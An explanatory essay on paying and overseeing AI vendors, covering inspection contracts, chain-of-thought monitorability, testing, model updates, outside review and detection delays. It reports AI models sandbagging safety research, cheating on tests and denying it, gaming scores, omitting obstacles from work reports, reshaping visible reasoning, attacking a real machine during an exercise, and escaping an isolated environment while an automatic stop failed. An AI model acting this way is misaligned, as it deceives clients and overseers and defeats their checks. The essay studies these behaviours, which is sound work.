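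Inspection costs can destroy the whole value of a deal. In Saig and colleagues' simplest example, the vendor has two models, one that costs it nothing and is worth nothing to the client, and another that costs 1 and is worth 2. The free signal is the same for both models, so it carries no information. An inspection costs 1 and always shows which model the vendor used.

If the client never inspects, the vendor uses the cheap model and the client gets 0. If the client inspects, it can get the vendor to use the better model by paying 1 for good work and nothing for bad. But the inspection costs another 1 and the work is worth 2, so the client again gets 0. If the two sides had trusted each other, they could have gained 1 in total. In the older agency models, where measuring the result is free, the client can always secure part of the gain by giving the vendor a share of the result.

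### Rare inspections and huge payments

The client can save money by inspecting at random, as it did with the human contractor's invoices, but in the two-model example the saving is unrealistically large. Suppose the client inspects one answer in a hundred and promises to pay 100 if that answer is good and nothing otherwise. The vendor still expects 0.01 × 100 = 1 for using the better model, which covers its cost. Inspections now cost the client only 0.01 on average, so its gain rises from 0 to 0.99.

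Inspecting one answer in a million and paying a million for it would be better still. The client can always improve its contract this way, so no best contract exists, but the client can get as close as it likes to the result it would have if inspections were free.

No real client and vendor would agree to this contract. The client could not afford the payment, and a vendor even slightly averse to risk would refuse a contract that almost always pays nothing. Dye avoided the problem by assuming that the agent is averse to risk and that payments have an upper limit. Saig and colleagues offer two simpler restrictions, either of which is enough.

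The client often cannot commit itself to a rate of inspection, because the vendor has no way to enforce it. Once the vendor has delivered good work, an inspection would cost the client 1 plus the payment of 100, and skipping it would cost nothing. The client would therefore never inspect, and a vendor that foresaw this would use the cheap model. Random inspection is believable only if the client is equally well off whether it inspects or not.

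The other restriction is that an inspection can lower the payment but never raise it. This suits work such as programming, where a closer look mostly finds faults. Suppose the client inspects half of the answers. It must promise 2 for a good answer that it inspects, so it must also pay at least 2 for every answer it doesn't inspect. Inspections cost 0.5 per answer on average, so the client spends at least 2.5 per answer, compared with 2 if it inspects every answer. The audits in the invoice example met this restriction because they could only void a payment.

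Under either restriction, the client no longer gains anything in the two-model example. Random inspection can still help a little in other cases. In an example with three models, inspecting every time a certain signal appears costs the client 6.6 in total. If inspections can only lower pay, inspecting 62.5% of the time reduces this to 6.375. If the client cannot commit to a rate, inspecting 52.5% of the time reduces it to 6.315. Savings of 3% or 4% are more believable than free inspections, though Saig and colleagues don't know how large the savings can get.

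### Two tests on benchmark scores

Saig and colleagues applied their contracts to two sets of published test results. The vendor in each case is hypothetical, and some of the costs are assumptions.

The first set, AlpacaEval, contains answers by various models to 805 questions. The vendor could use GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The free signal was whether an answer had more than 250 characters. The client could have a person compare the answer with one by GPT-4, at an assumed cost of 30 cents. An answer that won this comparison had an assumed value of $2 to the client.

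Under the best contract, the client inspects only the short answers. It pays $0.47 for a short answer that wins the comparison, nothing for one that loses, and $0.03 for any long answer. The vendor then does best by using GPT-4o, and the client gains $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than under the best contract without selective inspection.

By the paper's figures, the client pays the vendor about 5 cents per answer and spends about 3 cents on inspections. Running GPT-4o costs the vendor about half a cent, so most of the payment is an agency rent, like the invoice contractor's surplus. Without selective inspection, the client gains about $0.88, roughly what answers from GPT-4o mini are worth to it, so it does about as well by accepting the cheapest model as by paying for a better one.

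This contract would be easy to exploit. A short answer from GPT-4o earns the vendor about 22 cents on average, and a long one earns 3 cents. The vendor could raise its own income, and the client's bill for inspections, by telling the model to be brief. Saig and colleagues acknowledge that vendors can manipulate a measure such as length, and regard human judgement and software tests as harder to cheat. The 14% is also uncertain. When they repeatedly resampled the questions, the adaptive contract was strictly better about 90% of the time, and in those cases its advantage ranged from 1.5% to 21%.

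The second test used SWE-bench, a set of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix. The client wanted GPT-5, which fixed 65% of them. GPT-5 mini fixed 60% at about an eighth of the cost, so the vendor was strongly tempted to substitute it and the client had little chance of noticing. The client first checked two fixes and could then pay to check eight more.

The client's best policy depended on the price of a check. When checks were cheap, the client did best to check more repairs if the first two had both worked. When checks cost more, it did best to check more only if the first two had both failed, and when they were very expensive, it did best not to check any more. At one assumed price, the best plan was to check three repairs, then 17 more if necessary. Larger second samples generally left the vendor with less surplus because they made it easier to tell the models apart.

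These results show that selective inspection can be worthwhile under plausible conditions, but not how a real vendor would respond. The coding test also simulated each sample from a model's average success rate instead of taking it from actual work.

### When the client can leave at any time

Many clients buy AI services by subscription or pay as they go, and can stop at any time. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that the ability to stop can cause a contract that would otherwise work to fail.

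Suppose the client pays for each successful task but needs only one success, so it stops after the first. The vendor can use Claude Opus 4.1 or the older and cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Velasevic and colleagues take both models' success rates and costs from a public leaderboard for programming work.

| | Opus 4.1 | 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per task | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Vendor's cost per task | $27.03 | $8.05 |
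| Expected number of tasks until a success | 1.64 | 2 |
| Vendor's expected cost | $44.31 | $16.10 |

The client pays for exactly one success whichever model the vendor uses, so the cheaper model leaves the vendor $28.21 better off whether the price is $50 or $500. The better model is worth using under this contract only if it raises the success rate by at least as large a factor as it raises the cost. Here it succeeds 1.22 times as often and costs 3.36 times as much.

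A client that needs only one success, and can recognise it, may not mind. It waits a little longer, and the job costs much less to do. The failure matters more when the client has paid for the better model, or when failed attempts do damage before anyone notices them.

If the client knows in advance how many tasks there will be, the cheapest way to secure the better model is a large payment that the vendor receives only if every task succeeds. This contract fails if the client instead stays until the first failure, because the record then always contains a failure and the vendor is never paid. The vendor then uses whichever model loses it less money.

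Velasevic and colleagues look for a contract that makes the better model more profitable for the vendor whenever the client decides to stop. Their solution uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how well each model explains the results so far. After *S* successes and *F* failures by the models in the table, it is

*M* = (0.50/0.61)^*S* × (0.50/0.39)^*F*.

Each success multiplies *M* by 0.82 and each failure multiplies it by 1.28. A value above 1 means that the cheaper model would have been more likely to produce this record. When the client stops, it pays the vendor a fixed sum *B* if *M* is at most 1, and nothing otherwise. With these numbers, the vendor gets *B* if at least about 56% of the tasks succeeded. Over ten tasks, the vendor needs six successes to be paid, and further successes don't increase the payment.

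The sum has to be large enough for every way in which the client might stop:

*B* = the largest value, over all permitted stopping rules, of (extra cost of the better model) / (distance between the two models' records).

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of possible records. When the models are hard to tell apart, the distance is small and *B* is large.

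This can be expensive for a client that stops at its first success. If the first task succeeds, *M* is 0.82 and the vendor gets *B*. If the first fails and the second succeeds, *M* is 1.05 and the vendor gets nothing. The vendor therefore earns *B* only if the first task succeeds, which has probability 0.61 with the better model and 0.50 with the cheaper one, a difference of 0.11. The better model costs the vendor $28.21 more, so *B* must be at least 28.21/0.11, or about $256, to make it worth using. On average the client would pay 0.61 × $256 = $156 for a result that costs the vendor $44 to produce with the better model. Other stopping rules may require more. Many clients would do better to accept the cheaper model and pay its price.

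The rule is also harsh on honest vendors. In this example, a vendor that uses the better model goes unpaid 39% of the time. The client can be more lenient by paying whenever *M* is at most 1/α, for some α below 1. An honest vendor's chance of going unpaid is then at most α, no matter when the client stops. With α at 0.05, the vendor loses its payment only if the record is more than 20 times as likely under the cheaper model as under the better one. But leniency also helps a vendor that cheats, so *B* has to rise, and in tests with the leaderboard figures it rose as α fell. The markup over the payment needed when the end date is known also grew as the maximum length of the contract increased from 25 to 200 tasks.

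Calculating *M* requires knowing how often both models succeed. Velasevic and colleagues therefore propose a simpler check that needs only the success rate the vendor has promised. The client keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each task multiplies it by

1 + λ × (promised rate − result),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ sets how strongly each result counts. With a promised rate of 0.61 and λ at about 0.46, the score is identical to *M*. Values of λ near this one raise the necessary payment only slightly. The client still needs both models' success rates and costs to decide how large the payment should be.

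A vendor usually has more than two models, and a contract that deters one substitute may not deter the rest. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to get a vendor to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of 3.7 Sonnet over at most 25 tasks. It also deterred all the other Claude models on the leaderboard. In an invented example, though, they found that a contract can fail to deter a model that is both worse and more expensive than the one it was designed against.

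These success rates come from only 50 tasks, so a rate of 0.61 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between the two models in the table. A real client would need much more precise measurements before risking hundreds of dollars on the difference.

### Bargaining power, quality measures and costs

All these contracts assume that the client can set the terms. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that in practice the vendor sets the price and the customer has little leverage. Saig and colleagues reply that much of the market consists of large companies with long-term agreements, which can negotiate. Some vendors might also offer such contracts voluntarily. In the question-answering test, selective inspection made the more expensive model worth buying for the client, and Saig and colleagues find that the vendor can gain too. A small client buying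 from a public price list will probably have to rely on audits and on its freedom to leave.

Both sides must also agree on a measure of quality that they can apply before payment is due. Software tests meet this condition fairly well. Invoice work often does not, because some duplicate payments surface long after a monthly subscription has ended.

Finally, the vendor will respond to the payments as the theory predicts only if it knows what each model costs it and how often each succeeds. The client needs the same figures to choose the payments. Both papers estimate the vendor's costs from prices or bills for using the models, which may be far from the costs of a vendor that runs its own models. The costs also change quickly. In the September 2026 price list, output from GPT-6 Luna cost less than half as much as output from GPT-5.6 Luna. If the cost of the cheaper model in the stopping example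 fell from $8.05 to $4 a task, a payment of $256 would no longer deter the vendor from using it, and the client would have to offer about $330.

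## What a client can observe and what it can understand

Paying a vendor by results works only if the client can find out whether the work was good. If it was bad, the client also wants to know why, so it can prevent a repeat. Kolt argues that monitoring may fail with AI agents partly because people cannot interpret their decisions. That would make an AI agent less transparent than a human contractor, who can at least answer questions.

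The claim is partly right, but "transparent" covers at least four properties, and an AI agent does better than a person on some of them:

- Conduct is observable if something records it.
- Conduct is interpretable if someone can recover the reasons for it.
- Conduct is verifiable if a third party, such as an auditor or a court, could confirm what happened.
- Conduct is predictable if past conduct is a good guide to new cases.

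Any of these can exist without the others. An experienced clerk may spot forged invoices reliably without being able to explain how, so the clerk's work is predictable but hard to interpret. An AI model's developer stores every number inside the model, yet, as Rauba and colleagues note, it is difficult to work out what those numbers compute together. A vendor's log may record everything, but an outsider may still be unable to verify it because the vendor could have edited it.

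Researchers often use one term, "monitorability", to cover both observing and interpreting what a system does. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines it as how far people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The term is useful to someone trying to prevent an accident, but comparing an AI system with a human contractor gives different results for observing and for interpreting.

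### One wrongly rejected invoice

Suppose a supplier bills the client for 1,200 printer cartridges, of which 700 arrived on Monday and 500 on Thursday. The warehouse recorded each delivery separately. Whoever checks the invoice finds only Monday's record, concludes that the supplier overbilled by 500 cartridges, and rejects the invoice. The supplier complains, and the client wants to know what went wrong.

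| | Human contractor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The accounts system shows the rejection, but probably not what the clerk read first | A log can show every search, every document opened and the time of each |
| Interpretable | The clerk can say why the search stopped at Monday's record, though the answer may be an excuse | The AI agent can also state a reason, but the reason may have had little to do with the rejection |
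| Verifiable | An auditor can check the records and question the clerk, but cannot repeat the afternoon | An auditor can run the same invoice again, if the vendor kept the inputs and still has the same model |
| Predictable | The clerk will probably repeat the mistake until someone explains it, and rarely afterwards | The client can measure how often the mistake recurs, but a small change in the task may change the result |

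The clerk's main advantage is that the client can usually get a useful reason easily. A clerk who says "I searched by order number and took the first result" tells the client which other invoices to recheck and what to teach the other clerks. Clerks also misremember and make excuses, but the client has seen people do this all their life and can allow for it.

An AI agent will answer the same question just as readily. But Rauba and colleagues point out that a model's explanation of a decision is typically an after-the-fact reconstruction. The explanation may be correct, though the client has much less experience to judge it by.

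### What logs and repeated runs can establish

The client may not need the AI agent to explain its mistake, because the client can experiment instead. A model's output usually varies a little from run to run, so suppose the vendor runs the rejected invoice 100 times from the same starting point. The AI agent rejects it 83 times, which shows that the mistake was not a fluke. The vendor then merges the two delivery records into one and runs the invoice another 100 times, and the AI agent rejects it once. The split delivery therefore caused the mistake. A client could not run this experiment on a human clerk, who would remember the invoice by the second attempt.

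The experiment shows what triggers the mistake but not how far the problem extends. The AI agent might also make mistakes with part-returns or credit notes, and the client would have to test each separately. The clerk's one-sentence explanation about taking the first search result would have covered all these cases.

Clients can also test an AI agent far more thoroughly than a human contractor before hiring it. They can give it 1,000 old invoices whose correct treatment they already know, whereas a contractor would expect weeks of pay for the same trial. If the agent makes no mistakes, its error rate on invoices like these is probably below 0.3%, since the usual 95% upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials. But if only one invoice in 500 involves a split delivery, the sample will contain about two of them, and an agent that gets split deliveries wrong half the time has a one-in-four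 chance of handling both correctly. A client that knows which cases are awkward should therefore add a hundred of each. All such tests and audits rely on the sampled behaviour being representative, and it won't be if the model acts differently when it recognises a test.

An inquiry at Anthropic shows how much investigators can learn from records and repeated questioning. In January 2026, during a security exercise, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's computer. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*, Anthropic went through the model's written reasoning block by block and found that the model had considered in only 1% of the blocks that the machine might belong to an outsider. Anthropic later questioned the model repeatedly. A human employee questioned this way would remember the earlier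 interviews. In 79% of its answers the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and in the rest it called the machine real but assumed that the exercise included it. The two accounts conflict, so neither settles what the model "believed", but both leave out the possibility that the machine was real and outside the exercise, which was the case.

Such inquiries need reliable records and a model that investigators can still use. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that outside investigators of an incident at OpenAI had some unreliable transcripts and could not query the main model.

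Whoever runs an AI agent can observe its conduct, and that is usually the vendor, not the client. A vendor that has skimped on checks has a strong incentive to delete or alter the log, and the research on hidden tokens found that many vendors already withhold most of the text their models produce. However, the client's own accounts system can record which documents the agent opened, and the vendor cannot alter that record afterwards.

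### When stated reasons are worth collecting

Explanations are so cheap for an AI agent to produce that a client might as well demand one for every invoice. Whether it should do anything with them is another matter, and here the informativeness principle, which earlier justified putting audits in the invoice contract, is a good guide. Holmström proved it in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). For a contractor that dislikes risk and chooses between careful and careless work, the best payment *s* satisfies

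1/*u*′(*s*) = λ + μ × (1 − P(evidence | careless) / P(evidence | careful)).

Here *u*′(*s*) is how much the contractor values a little more money when its pay is already *s*. This value falls as pay rises, so the left side rises with pay. λ and μ are just large enough that the contractor accepts the job and prefers careful work. The evidence affects pay only through the ratio at the end, which compares how likely the evidence would be after careless work and after careful work. Evidence that leaves the ratio unchanged should therefore not affect pay.

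In the invoice contract, a batch went wrong with probability 0.4 after careless work and 0.1 after careful work, a ratio of 4. Suppose the human contractor also explains each failure. Careful clerks can name the document that misled them in 90% of failures, but careless clerks can do so in only 30%, because they often haven't opened it. The explanations therefore help the client judge how careful the work was, since a specific one lowers the ratio to 1.3 and a vague one raises it to 28.

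Now suppose that an AI agent gives a specific explanation for 90% of failures whether or not its vendor paid for careful checks. The ratio is 4 whether the explanation is specific or vague, so these explanations are useless as a basis for pay, however convincing they sound.

A good log can also make an AI agent's stated reason redundant. If the log shows that the agent opened only Monday's record, the statement "I checked only one record" adds nothing, but "I took the first record to be complete" might, provided that repeated runs support it.

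The principle does not cover everything the client cares about. It ignores the time people spend reading information. An explanation that adds nothing to a complete log can still save an auditor an hour by pointing to the right line. The principle also concerns only the vendor's pay, while a client may want a reason mainly to fix a problem. A reason helps with that if different reasons would lead to different repairs. If the warehouse entered Thursday's delivery late, the client should talk to the warehouse, but if the AI agent stopped searching too early, the vendor should change the software.

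How informative the reasons are depends on which text the client gets. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone, so this text can easily pass Holmström's test. A model's answers to questions asked afterwards are weaker evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

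Text written before the decision can still leave out what influenced it. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) cites experiments in which a hint in the prompt changed a model's answer but the model's reasoning never mentioned the hint. In invoice work, the hint might be a colleague's note that this supplier "always overbills". *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families and found failures even where the model needed the written reasoning to reach its answer. Some researchers had thought that such omissions happened only when a model had already worked out the answer internally and wrote the reasoning as a rationalization, which would have meant that the client could trust the reasoning on problems the model couldn't solve without it.

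Relying on stated reasons can also make them less trustworthy. *Learning to Be Monitored* notes that training a model to satisfy a monitor of its reasoning can encourage it to conceal misconduct. A vendor with a bonus for good explanations would be similarly tempted to improve the explanations and neglect the invoices, which is the multitask problem again. It is probably safer to use stated reasons to decide which invoices to audit, and to base pay on what the audits find.

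### Visible reasoning is becoming less reliable

Part of the case for collecting reasons is weakening as models improve. In testing new models before their release, UK AISI has found that they increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of the changes came faster than the institute had expected. The institute also says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

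Some of the causes lie in how developers build models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that the better a model learns to predict text in its initial training, the better it can reason without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Later training, on rewards or on text that other models wrote, can make a model better at controlling its visible reasoning. These two abilities are indirect measures of how much a monitor would miss, and OpenAI calls them imperfect. It nevertheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their visible reasoning as they become more intelligent. Clients who pay for a more intelligent model would therefore also get one that is harder to monitor in this way.

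Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that made models' reasoning more informative, both in models whose reasoning had deteriorated and in models whose reasoning had not. The method uses no feedback from a monitor, so it does not train a model to suit one particular monitor.

Whether a model reasons in words may also matter less than it seems. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that reason in words with models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. How well a monitor could tell that a model had relied on a hint depended more on the task, and on how much access the monitor had to the inside of the model, than on whether the reasoning was in words. Developers have that access, but a client that buys a service normally has only the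 text, and sometimes does not have the text either.

In *Loss of Oversight*, an earlier report from the institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and divided oversight into audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Visible reasoning can help a client at every stage, but it may be hardest to replace during use. Before deployment the client can run more test invoices, and after an incident it can rerun the invoice that went wrong, but there may be no time for either while the AI agent is working.

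### Quality before purchase

Before the client signs a contract, it faces a problem of hidden information, because the vendor has seen its AI agent fail and the client has not. Rauba and colleagues cite the economists' example of used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only the price of an average one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

The same could happen with invoice software. Suppose half of all vendors sell software worth 20 a batch to the client, and half sell software worth 8. The better software costs 16 a batch to run. A client that cannot tell the two kinds apart will pay at most 14, the average value, so the better vendors withdraw and only the worse software remains. The better vendors and the clients would both gain from a test that clients trusted.

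The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a test of roughly this kind. It gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best AI agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A client that ruled out AI agents because of the first result would have been relying on a badly outdated figure a year later.

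Even by the new figure, the best AI agent fell short of the professional on most projects. And a client can't tell from an average of 41.3% whether its own project would succeed.

A client can judge a human contractor from a few trials because people who are good at one task tend to be good at related ones. Suppose half of all contractors are good and get any invoice task right 90% of the time, while the other half do so 40% of the time. Before a trial, the client should expect a contractor to succeed at a task 65% of the time. If the contractor succeeds at matching invoices to orders, the chance that they are a good one rises from 50% to 69%. The client should then expect the contractor to succeed at a different task, such as checking tax codes, 75% of the time.

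If an AI agent's ability at one task were unrelated to its ability at the next, the successful trial would leave the forecast for tax codes at 65%. Real models are somewhere in between, since a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. But the exceptions are hard to foresee, and tasks that are closely related for a person may not be for a model.

Sometimes the description of a task is enough to change how well a model does it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra coding tasks that were matched except that some were described as research on AI safety and others as research on AI capabilities. As Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI's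 researchers had first noticed the problem in their own work with the model, and in most of those sessions its reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse. Mowshowitz quotes Marcus Williams, who suggests that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly.

Although invoice work is very different from AI safety research, an AI agent that passed its trial on ordinary invoices might do worse on a folder labelled "suspected fraud". The client would have to test the agent on that folder to find out.

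A model can also be honest in one respect and less so in another. The security company Gray Swan measures how often models game the score on a task instead of doing the task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A client comparing prices would not see this difference. Yet in OpenAI's own tests, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. A client that chose this model for its low rate of cheating could still receive a positive report that did not mention forty invoices the AI agent had been unable to open.

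Much of what clients can read about these systems comes from the companies that build them. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, make this point about information on the technology's risks. Some developers disclose a good deal, including unflattering results, as OpenAI did with both of its findings. But test scores from different companies are hard to compare. In November 2026 Anthropic warned that safety tests can be hard to reproduce, and that results can change with the order of the possible answers or with whether the questions are multiple-choice or open. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports that it advised developers to state how uncertain their results are and document how they ran each test.

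Even perfect documentation from the developer would describe only part of what a client is buying, because the vendor adds its own instructions, tools and checks to the model, and any of these can change how well it handles invoices. A client choosing between two vendors will learn more by testing both on the same few hundred of its own invoices than by reading the documentation.

### Why an update reopens the question

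A vendor that moves to a new model in effect replaces its whole staff at once, whereas a human contractor that replaces one clerk still has others who can train the newcomer. The new model is usually better on average, but what the client learned about the old one may no longer hold.

Visible reasoning is a clear example. In research from earlier in 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". It has also tested how often a model can alter its visible reasoning when instructed to, which OpenAI considers undesirable because it makes the reasoning less reliable as evidence. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports the results for three successive models, for reasoning of similar length:

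| Model | Share of cases in which it followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A client with good grounds for accepting the first model's stated reasons would have needed to reconsider by the third. A model that can alter its reasoning on request may not do so unasked, and GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other safety tests. But the client still has to check again, because the update improved some things and worsened others.

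The best protection is a fixed set of test invoices that the client runs after every update, without giving the vendor the answers in advance. The client should compare individual mistakes as well as totals. Suppose the old model got 20 invoices in 1,000 wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong, including nine that the old model handled correctly. The new model makes fewer mistakes, but the client's staff have learned to watch for the old ones and will probably miss the nine new ones. The client also has to know when the model has been updated. If the vendor does not announce an update, the audits for detecting a substituted model may reveal it.

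### Outside review of a developer's claims

Some claims are impossible for any client to check, so clients must rely on someone with better access. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviews what AI companies claim about their models. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A developer that opens its records to such a reviewer is engaging in a form of bonding, because it gives up some secrecy to make its claims more believable.

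In October 2026 METR published its review of the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It could not confirm much of Anthropic's argument, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

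If a system is judged safe mainly because it cannot do much harm, that finding no longer applies once a more capable system replaces it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 about three weeks after the review appeared.

For the review, METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have formed too favourable a view and had no way to correct it.

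METR has sometimes rejected a developer's conclusion or reasoning. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined a claim that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support it. A review can also lead a company to change its text. For METR's review of a sabotage risk report (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and then a revised version, and METR expected the public report to be changed to match.

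The reviewer still depends on the company under review. For a later report, on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, Anthropic invited METR and gave it internal data over about 11 weeks. METR called this access unprecedented. But according to Chan and Huamani, Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. A reviewer that needs to be invited back may also hesitate to criticize the company harshly, though METR's published criticisms suggest that it has not hesitated much.

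A company that outsources its invoice processing will not get a review on this scale, and a low risk of catastrophe is no evidence that an AI agent pays the right suppliers. The company can ask for a contract that provides for a much smaller review, in which an auditor whom both sides trust picks a random sample of rejected invoices, reads the unedited logs and reruns those invoices on the same version of the model. The vendor would have to keep that version available for as long as suppliers can dispute a rejection, and would presumably charge for this.

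## Monitoring work that is faster than human review

A complete log of an AI agent's work helps a client only if someone reads it in time to limit the losses. A clerk who misreads a supplier's new invoice format may spoil a few dozen invoices before a colleague notices. An AI agent can spoil thousands in the same time. The difference comes from speed (the number of actions one copy of the software takes per hour), scale (the number of copies at work), and correlation (the tendency of the copies to make the same mistake).

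Companies can easily run more copies of an AI agent. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once and more than a tenth ran at least 16, according to a Russian news report on the company's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Supervision is harder to expand. Xian and colleagues note that growing organisations face rising monitoring costs and cannot replicate good managers. A client that runs more copies of its AI agent by paying for the computing still cannot copy the accounts manager who recognises a forgery.

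Correlated errors make losses rarer but larger. Suppose each of ten clerks has a 1% chance of misreading a new invoice format, independently of the others. On average, 0.1 clerks misread a new format, and more than two almost never do. Ten copies of one AI model with the same instructions may all read 99 new formats in 100 correctly and all misread the other one. The average number of errors is the same, but when the copies fail, the loss is ten times as large as one clerk's mistake. However, one correction then fixes all ten copies.

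### What a late stop costs

A simple formula gives the average loss before someone stops the work:

expected loss = action rate × error rate × harm per error × detection delay.

The action rate is the speed of each copy multiplied by the number of copies. The detection delay runs from the first faulty action until the work stops. The figures below are only illustrative.

| | Human pace | AI pace |
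|---|---|---|
| Invoices per hour | 40 | 4,000 |
| Errors per hour, if 1% are wrong | 0.4 | 40 |
| Loss per hour, at $200 an error | $80 | $8,000 |
| Loss after a delay of 40 hours | $3,200 | $320,000 |
| Delay that keeps the loss at $3,200 | 40 hours | 24 minutes |

A weekly check that was adequate for the clerks would be a hundred times too infrequent for the AI agent. The agent's work is no worse, since the loss per invoice is the same in both columns, but it processes far more invoices before the client reacts to the fault. An error rate of 0.01% would bring the agent's hourly loss back to $80.

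Ordinary trading software caused a loss of this kind in 2012, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission described in a 2013 order against the American broker Knight Capital. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. While processing 212 customer orders, the system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. A person working by hand could have entered very few of those orders in that time. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and staff did not act on them. During the crisis, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked.

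A client should test whether it can stop the work as well as whether it can detect a fault, because quick detection is not enough if the work continues. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli news report that draws on Reuters and Bloomberg, describes an OpenAI test in which an AI agent found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system detected this within minutes, but the automatic stop failed and the agent kept going for more than two hours. At the AI pace in the table, a client would lose about $670 if the work stopped after five minutes and $16,000 if it stopped after two hours.

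### What a sample catches

Few clients can check every invoice, so most will check a sample. If a share *e* of the invoices is wrong, a random sample of *n* contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including an error. If only 0.01% are wrong, the chance is 3%, and the client would need to check about 30,000 invoices to raise it to 95%.

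Rare errors can matter as much as common ones. An error that affects 0.01% of invoices and costs $20,000 does as much harm on average as one that affects 1% and costs $200. Random sampling suits common, low-cost errors, but to catch rare, expensive ones, the client should choose what to check based on what could go wrong, for example by checking every large payment and every payment to a new bank account.

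Sampling also determines the detection delay. If the client checks one invoice in 16, picked at random, it will on average find the sixteenth error. At $200 each, 16 errors cost $3,200, however fast the work is. What changes is the amount of checking:

- At 40 invoices an hour, one in 16 means 2.5 checks an hour. If a thorough check takes six minutes, this occupies a quarter of one person's time.
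- At 4,000 an hour, it means 250 checks an hour, or 25 people.

These figures are calculated as if people check each invoice immediately and never miss an error, so the true requirement is higher. They also show why a client that keeps its old accounts team to do the checking is less protected than before.

### Before, after, automatically or in stages

A client can arrange its checks in several ways, and most clients will need more than one of them.

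| Form of review | How it limits the loss | What it costs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | It stops an error before any harm | A person's time on every item, and waiting | The person stops reading |
| Review afterwards | It shortens the detection delay | Time on a sample, plus the harm done in the meantime | The harm is permanent |
| Automatic checks | They work at the speed of the AI agent | Writing the rules and dealing with false alarms | Nobody foresaw the error |
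| Staged release | It keeps the action rate low at first | Savings that arrive later | The fault appears after the last stage |

Human approval costs little per item, but the total is large. Suppose a person who earns $30 an hour takes two minutes to approve or refuse an invoice, so each decision costs $1. If 1% of invoices contain an error and each error causes an average of $200 of harm, an unchecked invoice causes an average of $2 of harm, so approval is worthwhile if the person catches more than half of the errors. But checking 4,000 invoices an hour would require about 133 people, which would remove much of the benefit of using an AI agent.

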